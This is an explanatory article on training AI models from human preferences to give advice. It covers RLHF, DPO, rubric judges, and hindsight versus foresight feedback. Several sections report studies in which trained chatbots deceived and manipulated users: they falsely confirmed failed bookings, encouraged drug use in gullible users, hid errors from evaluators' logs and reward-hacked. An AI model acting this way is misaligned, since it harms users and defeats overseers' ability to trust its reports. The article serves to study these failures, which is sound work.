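# Training AI Models on Human Preferences to Give Step-by-Step Guidance and Advice

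## What AI guidance is and how preferences are used to train it

AI guidance is an answer from an AI model that somebody means to act on. It can be a sequence of steps towards a goal, such as how to replace a broken light switch, or advice on a decision, such as whether to leave a secure job for an offer from a start-up. This guidance comes from large language models, which learn to continue text from an enormous amount of it and which companies then train further to behave as helpful assistants. Some of this further training uses preference comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, usually before anyone has acted on either.

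Requests for guidance make up a large part of what people type into AI models. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages, one per conversation, from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. General how-to advice made up 8.5% of the messages. At the June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, that would be about 220 million requests daily. This figure is too low if guidance means anything a person intends to act on, because the classification counts recipes as information-seeking and has separate categories for health, fitness and relationships. How-to advice is part of a broader class called "Practical Guidance", which also includes tutoring and brainstorming and held steady at about 29% of use. Practical Guidance was still among the leading uses by August 2026, according to OpenAI's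 *From asking to doing* (2026), which put the number of ChatGPT users above one billion.

### Correct, safe and usable

A reader can check many answers immediately. The name of the US president in 2006 is right or wrong, and a programmer can run code against a set of tests in seconds. Guidance is harder to check because its value depends on what the reader does next. Chatterji and colleagues illustrate the difference between information and guidance with the Boston Marathon. The qualifying times are the same whoever asks, but a training plan has to fit one person's goals and fitness. The plan's results, such as better fitness or a torn muscle, appear weeks after the conversation.

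In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between executable and descriptive procedures, defining a procedure as a goal-conditioned sequence of actions. An executable procedure runs in an environment, such as a simulated household, and the outcome shows whether it was right. A descriptive procedure is only text about the actions, such as a chatbot's instructions for replacing a kitchen tap, so there is no outcome to grade the text by unless a person follows it.

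Someone judging such a text could be asking whether it is correct, whether it is safe or whether it is usable.

Guidance is correct if the steps lead to the goal. For the switch, that means the light works afterwards. A single omission can make guidance fail. In one example from Chang and colleagues, a model explained how to sell a share of a jointly owned flat but left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to say whether they want to buy it. With the job offer, the goal itself is in doubt. People sometimes find out what they wanted from work only by taking the job, and nobody can see how the other choice would have gone.

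Guidance is safe if following it, even imperfectly, does no serious harm. Suppose the instructions for the switch say to turn off the circuit breaker and then move straight on to the screws. They work for a reader who turns off the right breaker, but a reader who turns off the wrong one is about to touch a live wire. An extra line about checking the wires with a voltage tester would protect that reader and take everyone else a minute. Similarly, encouragement to accept the start-up's offer does more damage to someone who resigns before the offer is in writing.

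Guidance is usable if the reader can carry it out. In another example from *How2Everything*, a model's recipe for glazed nuts omitted the cooking times and whether to keep the lid on the slow cooker. Chang and colleagues count this as a critical failure, a flaw serious enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal, and their definition explicitly includes procedures too vague to follow. Career advice such as "build your network" is too vague in the same way.

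An answer can easily have some of these properties without the others. The switch instructions without the voltage test are correct and usable, but their safety depends on a careful reader and a well-labelled fuse box. Instructions with a warning at every step may protect more people, but many may give up before finishing. A judge comparing two answers must weigh all these properties in a single choice, and the training data contain only that choice.

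Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method later applied to ChatGPT with slight changes. For a while they asked their labellers, paid contractors who judged the answers, to mark potentially harmful outputs. They stopped because this required "too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used", and relied on narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, they prioritised helpfulness to the user in training but told labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the model was trained and evaluated on somewhat different criteria.

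### The standard training sequence

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) still treats the InstructGPT recipe as the foundation of modern practice. The book's title is the usual name for the method, often shortened to RLHF. Preference-based fine-tuning is the broader term for any further training that makes a model produce more of what the comparisons favour.

The starting point is a model that can only continue text. Lambert shows one such model the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gives the right name, then continues with fragments of unrelated web pages.

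Ouyang and colleagues first hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, which are good answers to requests. They then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate these demonstrations. This stage used about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types in). The later stages of training start from the resulting model.

Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and two labellers agreed on a pair about 73% of the time. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the labellers had to infer what those people wanted. For example, one sample prompt in the paper asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A labeller ranking the answers does not know what the career is and will not find out whether any of the ideas helped.

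Human judgement is too slow and expensive to score every answer a model writes during training, so the comparisons go into a reward model. This is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. For two answers A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

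P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all the pairs. If the model gives A a reward 1 higher than B's, the loss on that pair is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer changes nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards.

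The size of one answer's lead over another reflects how reliably judges choose it, which can differ from how much better it is. Suppose only a quarter of judges notice that one version of the switch instructions lacks a voltage test, and the rest pick at random. The version with the test then wins 62.5% of its comparisons, a lead of about 0.5. If nearly all judges notice clumsy wording, a clumsily worded answer falls much further behind.

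The InstructGPT reward model correctly predicted labellers' choices 72.4% of the time when it had been trained on data from those labellers, and 69.6% of the time when it had not. Labellers agreed with each other about as often, so most of the model's errors probably come from disagreement among people.

In the last stage the model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. There is an obvious danger here. The reward model learned from answers that resembled those of the starting model, and its scores mean less and less as the text moves away from them. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting:

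average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the average of log(trained(y) / start(y)) over the answers y that the model writes, where start(y) and trained(y) are the probabilities of an answer before and after this stage. The number β (beta) sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on a known result about this objective, which is that its best solution has a simple form:

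trained(y) = start(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove the formula, we can write r(y) as β × log(exp(r(y)/β)), which turns the objective into β log Z minus β times the divergence between the trained model and the right-hand side of the formula. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest exactly when they match.

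For example, suppose the starting model gives only two answers to the question about the light switch. It gives A, which includes the voltage test, 20% of the time and B, which omits it, 80% of the time. The reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, so it predicts that 73% of judges would choose A. With β = 1, the weights are 0.2 × e² = 1.48 for A and 0.8 × e = 2.17 for B, so the trained model gives A 1.48 / (1.48 + 2.17), or about 40%, of the time. This rises to 65% with β = 0.5 and 99.98% with β = 0.1.

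So the trained model doesn't necessarily reproduce the spread of opinion among its judges. When the penalty for drifting is low, it gives almost everyone the answer that 73% of the judges prefer. That is good here, because A is the safer answer. But if 73% had preferred B because it was shorter, the trained model would almost never have included the voltage test. The formula has no term for whether the light comes on. Its only information about quality is r, which comes from immediate approval, meaning people's judgements of guidance before its consequences are known.

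Real training only approaches this optimum, because Z covers every possible answer and takes too much computation to calculate. Lambert points out that in the standard set-up the reward applies to the complete reply, and the reply does not affect the next prompt. A ten-step answer on replacing a switch therefore gets a single score, and training leaves out the user's next message, which might report that the wires are not the colours given in the instructions.

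The method worked very well by its own measure, labellers' preferences. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT scored higher on a public test of truthfulness and made up fewer facts in tasks such as summarising. The improvement therefore went beyond labellers' preferences, although none of these measurements involved a person acting on an answer.

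### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to leave out the separate reward model. If the best trained model follows from the rewards, one can run the formula backwards and read the rewards off the model: r(y) = β × log(trained(y) / start(y)) + β × log Z. The awkward Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference. That leaves a loss that involves nothing except the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under the two models:

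loss = −log σ(β × log(trained(chosen) / start(chosen)) − β × log(trained(rejected) / start(rejected)))

where σ is the logistic function. In the case of the light switch with β = 1, the trained model has raised A from 20% to about 40% and lowered B from 80% to about 60%. The two logarithms are 0.70 and −0.30, their difference is 1, and the logistic function of 1 is the 73% that the reward model had predicted. Each training update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with most force on the pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. In experiments on summaries, dialogue and the sentiment of generated text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, this did as well as the older procedure or better. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training among its advantages. For guidance, though,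 it changes little of substance. The comparisons are the same, and so is the optimum they define.

### Current practice: AI judges, principles and rubrics

Preference-based fine-tuning is now one stage among several. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, which trains first on about a million instructions with answers, then on about a million preference pairs, and then on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics problems. In his account, the preference stage is largely about style and qualities that are hard to quantify. He gives an example in which models are asked how to sleep better. An early model offers a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room, while a modern answer has headings, a list of quick steps to try tonight and a closing rule of thumb. The modern answer also adds substance, such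 as advice to get morning light and to see a clinician if the trouble persists, but much of the difference is layout, and a judge comparing the two answers on a screen sees both at once.

The judge is also increasingly an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. Some AI judges work from written principles. In Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic introduced for its Claude models, a model compares answers using a list of rules in plain language. Other AI judges work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives a typical formula, in which the reward is the weighted sum of the criteria that apply, with negative weights for faults, divided by the total positive weight.

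Rubrics are attractive for open-ended tasks, which *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes as having no automatic check of overall quality, imposing several requirements at once, and allowing many valid answers. Guidance on a light switch or a job offer fits that description closely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the model being trained acts as the judge, on data with rubrics attached, and the process needs only a small set of human annotations. A criterion such as "tells the reader to test the wires" at least has the judge assess safety separately. But somebody still has to think of the criterion, and the judge still evaluates the guidance only by reading it.

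A language model can also act as a simulated user, playing the person who seeks guidance. It can ask a follow-up question or report that a step has failed, so researchers can run thousands of exchanges without recruiting anyone.

Two known failures of such training are sycophancy and reward hacking. Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts warrant. Someone who has half decided to join the start-up will enjoy reading that the plan is bold and well thought out, and if judges reward answers like that, the model will produce more of them. Reward hacking is raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure. One example is length bias, which Lambert mentions as a familiar problem in RLHF. If judges tend to prefer longer answers, a model can gain reward by padding its instructions. The penalty on drifting limits reward hacking to some extent,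 but a given amount of drift incurs the same penalty whether the guidance improves or only the score does.

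## Theory of judging advice before anyone has followed it

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked how to get GPT-3 to give the best health advice it could. She thought its training on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies might enable it to give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it had been trained only to continue text, so it tended to answer medical questions the way a random internet user would. Training on human feedback is the obvious way to get better advice from such a model, but trainers who lack the medical knowledge it gained from that text can't tell its best advice from advice that only sounds right.

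A program that learns the board game Go doesn't have this problem. Every game ends in a win or a loss, so the program can keep improving past the point where people understand its moves.

Cotra proposed a test called "sandwiching", which uses a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people, such as laypeople and doctors in the case of health advice. The laypeople train the model using the method being tested, while the doctors stay out of the training and only check the result. If the advice reaches the doctors' standard, the method has supplied something that the laypeople's own judgement lacked. Cotra expected such methods to include models that explain technical terms to the trainers, and ways of splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. She hoped that a method that worked in several fields, for people at several levels of expertise, would still work once a model knew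 more than the best doctor and nobody could run the check.

One critic replied that the most likely result was a model whose output looks good to its supervisors without being good. The critic saw people's inability to reliably evaluate outcomes as the main problem, and argued that a project that measures its success entirely by human feedback is therefore bound to fail. The critic compared the trainers to a business owner who knows what the business needs but not the law, and who hires a lawyer unfamiliar with the business to draft a contract. Although people have been in this position for centuries, an owner with legal training would still usually get a better contract. Cotra agreed that this was a major danger, but she doubted that plain human feedback would produce the most impressive results, and she thought that attempts at sandwiching could lead researchers to the missing ideas.

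Sandwiching answers the critic where expert knowledge is enough to catch the problem, because doctors would notice advice that impresses only laypeople. But the doctors are also judging advice that no patient has followed yet. An electrician checking instructions for a light switch will spot a missing voltage test but may not foresee which step a beginner will misread. For the job offer, it is hard to say who the experts would be.

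### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the critic's worry a mathematical form. In their set-up a user talks to a model until time k and then acts for N further steps. What matters is the user's utility over that later period:

U = sum of γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ), from t = k to t = k + N

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is what the user does, and r is how good that action in that state is for a person with preferences θ. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A pleasant conversation that ends in a bad purchase has low utility because r depends on what the user does.

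Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so a judge has to estimate it. Let z be the user's state of mind at that point, including whatever the model has led them to believe. Let EU(s, z) be the utility to expect if the world is really in state s and a user in state of mind z goes on to act in it. Liang and colleagues define two estimates:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs b(s | z)

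hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a world model P(s)

Someone who rates an answer immediately reports something like its foresight value. To estimate the hindsight value, a world model simulates what happens after the user acts, and the rater sees the simulated result before judging the answer. The world model predicts the state of the world and the results of the user's actions without having seen the conversation.

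Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether a certain dimmer switch will work with their LED bulbs, and the true chance that it will is 10%. A working dimmer is worth 1 to the shopper, a flickering one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot gives the true odds, the shopper buys nothing, and the answer's foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it says the dimmer works with LED bulbs and the shopper becomes 95% sure of this, the shopper buys it. The false answer has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, based on the shopper's belief, and a hindsight value of 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, based on the true chance.

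The same thing holds in general. Write m for the model's reply, b_m for the beliefs it produces, a_m for the action the user then takes, and u(a, s) for the utility of action a in state s:

foresight(m) = sum over s of b_m(s) × u(a_m, s)

hindsight(m) = sum over s of P(s) × u(a_m, s)

The reply affects the foresight value through both the action and the beliefs used to evaluate that action. If two replies lead to the same action, their hindsight values are equal, but the reply that makes the action look better has the higher foresight value, so training on foresight favours it. Training on hindsight rewards the model for raising the user's hopes only if that leads to a better action.

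Hindsight doesn't reward truthfulness itself, however. If a false reason gets the shopper to buy the right dimmer, the hindsight value is as high as it would have been with the true reason. A lie scores lower only when it leads to a worse choice, or when the rater discovers it and objects.

To see how large the effect on training can be, suppose that raters compare the false claim about the dimmer with an honest answer. Before buying the dimmer, 80% prefer the false claim, but only 10% do after trying it at home. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in reward between two answers is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer the first. The gap between the false claim and the honest answer is therefore ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, when raters judge before buying, and ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −ln 9, or about −2.20, when they judge after trying the dimmer.

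Preference-based fine-tuning multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference between the answers' rewards and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model. With β = 0.5 and equal starting odds, ratings collected before the purchase give exp(2 ln 4) = 16, so the trained model is 16 times as likely to give the false claim as the honest answer. With the same model, training method and answers, ratings collected after the purchase make the honest answer 81 times as likely as the false claim.

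Starting with a more honest model would help only partly. If the model made the false claim 1% of the time at the start, training on the early ratings would still raise this to about 14%. Adding a few late ratings wouldn't fix the problem either. If a fraction h of the raters judge after the purchase and a reward model learns from all the ratings, the share preferring the false claim is 0.8 − 0.7h, which falls below one half only when h exceeds about 43%.

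### Does the simulated outcome depend on the advice?

The argument for hindsight requires the world model's beliefs to be independent of what the user was told, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. They claim that an inaccurate world model is then tolerable, because its errors don't depend on the text shown to the user and training doesn't reward the advising model for distorting that text. They also report that, in training experiments, hindsight did much better than immediate approval, including with a weak world model.

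In a shop, it is easy to keep the simulated outcome separate from the advice. A table records what each product can do, so the simulator's only other input is which one the customer bought. Instructions are harder, because what the reader does at each step depends on how that step is worded. A simulated user could turn the instructions into actions, and a world model without access to the instructions could turn the actions into results. But if the simulated user reports "I switched off the correct breaker" because the instructions assumed it, that assumption still reaches the world model.

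Independent errors can do damage too. Training on hindsight favours advice that leads to actions the world model rates highly, including some that it overrates. If the world model always predicts that people will find the right breaker, the voltage test will seem to waste a minute, and training will tend to remove it. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which is about training models to forecast events, argues that an AI judge re-reading the forecaster's information can pass on its own biases, while a real outcome adds evidence that nobody had at the time of the forecast. A simulated outcome is somewhere in between, because it can give the rater information that the shopper didn't have but can't correct the simulator's own mistakes about dimmers.

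It also matters how much of the outcome the rater sees. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two met the requirement, at $770 and $950. A model trained with partial hindsight, in which raters learn only about the item they bought, told the customer that the $950 one was the only suitable option. The customer bought it and the racks were adjustable, so the customer could not tell from the outcome that a cheaper machine also met the requirement.

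Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the error from stopping the simulation after N steps. If rewards lie between a lowest and a highest value, the measured difference in utility between two policies is off by at most γ^(N+1) × (highest − lowest) / (1 − γ). With weekly rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 after 20 weeks and 0.05 after 50. For a more patient person with γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 after 50 weeks, and reducing it to 0.05 takes more than 14 years. This is a worst case, and the faults in most purchases show up much sooner. The theorem is also narrower than the argument it supports, since it covers only the future the rater doesn't see and assumes that what the rater does see is accurate.

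Even accurately reported outcomes depend partly on luck. Electrical instructions that omit a voltage test usually work, and a rater who sees the light come on has no reason to mark them down. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in training AI agents, where a signal computed only from results is the same for two attempts with the same result, whether the agent judged its chances well or badly. If a start-up succeeded, an adviser who had been certain it would and one who had called it a gamble would get the same credit.

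In some settings, judging advice in advance is safer than judging it by its results. *MONA* (2025) trains agents on tasks of several steps, rewarding each step partly by an overseer's forecast of where it will lead and giving no credit for what later happens. This stops the agent from learning long plans to game the final score. In a simulated loan-application task, replacing the overseer's forecast with one obtained by playing the task through to its end brought the gaming back, and loan decisions depended on the applicant's nationality. Rewards for guidance can also be gamed if they rely on a poor measure of the outcome. For example, a chatbot rewarded when customers don't return items could improve its score by making returns sound difficult.

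### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A similar problem arises when the results already exist but the evaluator can't see all of them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case. In its main example, an assistant has two pieces of software to install, and the evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention the second installation, the evaluator has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

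Formally, the evaluator sees observations, forms a belief about the events behind them, and prefers whichever course of events has the higher expected value under that belief. Let G be the true value of a course of events and G_obs the value it appears to have. The standard training method assumes that evaluators see everything, so it learns G_obs and trains the model to maximise that. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

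overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues compare the model that is truly best with the model that looks best to evaluators, in the case where neither is best by the other's measure. They prove that, if the same events always produce the same observations, the model that looks best must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the model looks better because evaluators overestimate it more. In overjustification, it reduces underestimation at the expense of real performance.

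The average of G_obs − G over everything a model does equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The model that looks best has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the truly best model, so its average difference is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation than the truly best model. The proof doesn't assume that the model intends to deceive, and Lang and colleagues note that it also applies to direct preference optimisation.

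The fault that training produces depends on what the evaluator suspects. If evaluators rarely suspect that a log showing no errors is hiding one, training favours hiding errors. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message, and an overly sceptical evaluator assumes that the assistant did nothing. Training then favours a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

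None of this would happen if the evaluator were an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the model behaved and how the world worked, because training would have no systematic error to exploit. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it shows that the problem comes from evaluators' mistaken beliefs and that missing information alone is not enough to cause it.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea that training could correct for evaluators' beliefs. If an evaluator approves of a robot hand hovering in front of a ball because they think it has grasped the ball, the training should reward grasping. Lang and colleagues show that this can work, but that even unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs can't distinguish two sets of values if both have the same average under those beliefs for everything the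 evaluator might observe. In the installation example, a successful run looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the comparisons reveal only an average value for the two cases. In four small simulations, correcting for beliefs produced the best behaviour three times and the standard method never did, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck.

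Their model also assumes that observations depend only on what happened, and sets aside systems that report on their own results, such as an asset manager that assures its clients their savings are growing. Advice normally affects observations too, because the person asking for it gets much of their picture of the situation from the answer itself. The evaluator of an installation could ask for a fuller log, but no log exists for advice that nobody has followed.

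### Whose benefit, and over what period

Whether an outcome is simulated or real, someone still has to decide when to evaluate it and whether it is good. The shopper will know within a minute whether the dimmer flickers, but the start-up job might look like a mistake after three months, a success after two years, and a mistake again when the company folds.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. They accept that immediate preferences are a reasonable target for coding or summaries, but they are concerned about relationships, hard decisions and personal goals, where people trust mentors and therapists partly because they will say unwelcome things. One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals.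 "They're probably just busy" may be a good reply on any one evening, but repeated over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the relationship, a problem that raters would miss if they judged each reply separately.

In the proposed mode, the user would choose a role for the model: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator, or a coach that challenges the user. Anderson and colleagues describe several training signals for this mode, which take very different amounts of effort. The easiest is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, although researchers would first have to show that these scores predict outcomes that matter. A harder option is to use a model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The hardest is to follow up with people and prefer the conversations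 that led to less regret.

Regret is a sparse and noisy signal. Most users won't answer a questionnaire months later, and much that is unrelated to the advice will have happened to those who do. Suppose that better career advice raises the share of people who are content with their decision a year later from 50% to 55%, which would be an impressive effect for a conversation. By the usual statistical formula, a study would need replies from about 1,600 people per version of the advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one user in ten responds, that means 16,000 conversations per version, and the result wouldn't show which sentence made the difference. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult and a risk to privacy, but argue that companies already train on signals such as engagement, which also affect people's lives in the long run and which nobody audits.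 They ask for follow-ups that are voluntary and collect as little data as possible.

The other worry is paternalism. A model that optimises for someone's well-being needs a view of what well-being is, and may press that view on a person who only wanted an answer. Anderson and colleagues would have the mode explain briefly why it disagrees, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and let the user overrule it or switch it off. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. These safeguards seem adequate for someone who has thought about what they want from a coach, but they offer less help to people who keep asking for reassurance, who may be the least likely to turn the mode on and the quickest to turn it off.

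Choosing a mode also doesn't settle which version of the person should judge the result. The definitions that Liang and colleagues use hold the user's preferences θ fixed, but advice can change what people want as well as what they believe. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a system trained to satisfy people's future preferences has an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Hindsight was meant to remove this incentive where it acts on beliefs, but here it acts on wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that appealing to what someone would want if better informed doesn't settle what to do when their values really change, or how to weigh their past, present and future selves against one another. Someone who joins the start-up may come to enjoy risk, but if they had stayed where they were, they might have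 come to value security, and in either case they could honestly say afterward that the advice was good.

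## Training experiments that reward approval or later outcomes

In theory, immediate approval favours advice that raises false hopes, so a chatbot trained on approval should start to give such advice. Two research groups tested versions of this prediction in 2024, one with simulated users and the other with human evaluators. Later experiments replaced approval with hindsight feedback or with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether whoever followed the advice succeeded.

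### Chatbots trained on users' approval

An AI company can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users for free, but has to pay labellers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that had already received safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated chatbot then held the next round of conversations.

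There were four settings. In the therapy setting, users described a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that supported them. In the booking setting, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. In the action-advice setting, users were considering trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the political setting, the wording of each question revealed the user's opinion.

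At first the chatbot behaved well in most of these conversations, although it already agreed too readily with users' politics. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged violence, theft and drug use, sometimes with practical tips. It told users that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It also agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

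The action-advice setting shows that feedback given after users act on advice can also reward bad advice. Simulated users acted on the advice mid-conversation, and Williams and colleagues made the harmful action lead to a good experience. Users who had tried it tended to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. Still, someone who asks about smoking will know whether they enjoyed their first cigarette long before they know how smoking has affected their lungs.

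Williams and colleagues then tested a new version of the therapy setting in which not every user rewarded bad advice. Most users were independent and rated responsible replies more highly, but a minority were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the user descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

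This is less surprising because the formula for the best trained model applies to each prompt separately. If a prompt contains clues about who is asking, the best reply to a gullible user doesn't depend on how many other users are sensible. If gullible users are rare, training just has fewer examples to learn from. Using paid labellers offers some protection, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer and can learn only the tricks that work on labellers in general.

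Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. Mixing in public datasets of comparisons about helpfulness and safety did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when these datasets made up 75% of the training data. Using an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but none of the four versions that Williams and colleagues tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was worse at spotting. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline replies that remained.

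Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. The trained chatbots' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were often no worse than before, and there was no difference when only 2% of therapy users rewarded bad advice. Adding the safety data improved the scores, but the chatbot still gave harmful advice in the therapy setting. A company relying on these tests would have wrongly concluded that the fix had worked.

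All the ratings came from language models instructed on how to rate, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues argue that a few are enough, given the result with 2% of users. That seems right for therapy. The booking result requires an even weaker assumption, because anyone who can't see the error message might thank the chatbot for a ticket that doesn't exist. Training also produced harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

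### Human evaluators with a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined whether RLHF makes answers harder for people to judge. It reported a large effect, but a later review found serious errors in the study's code.

The two tasks were reading comprehension and programming. Neither involves guidance, but both have known right answers, so the researchers could measure evaluators' mistakes. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. The reading task had 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and the programming task had 10, all students with programming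 experience. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a general reward model based on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

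| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, although the answers were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were worse than chance at judging whether answers were correct. They were still careful, using the full three minutes in the reading task and writing slightly more tests in the programming one. Their comments suggest that the trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less, and that the trained programming model wrote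 tangled code that happened to pass the evaluators' own tests.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward given only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. These models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the reward didn't depend on the explanation, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. The same could happen with guidance, because rewarding correct advice doesn't by itself produce reasons that help a reader decide whether to trust it.

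Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs may account for a large part of these findings. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say that their counter-evidence is not comprehensive. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Carroll was one of the two lead authors of the study of therapy and booking chatbots.

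So the figures in the table are not a reliable guide to the effects of ordinary preference training. Even without the bugs, the programming result would be weak evidence about those effects, because a reward for passing two easy tests is a cruder target than a model of human preferences. It is still plausible that people become worse at judging a model trained on their approval, but this experiment no longer gives that idea much support.

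### Immediate approval and hindsight in simulated shops

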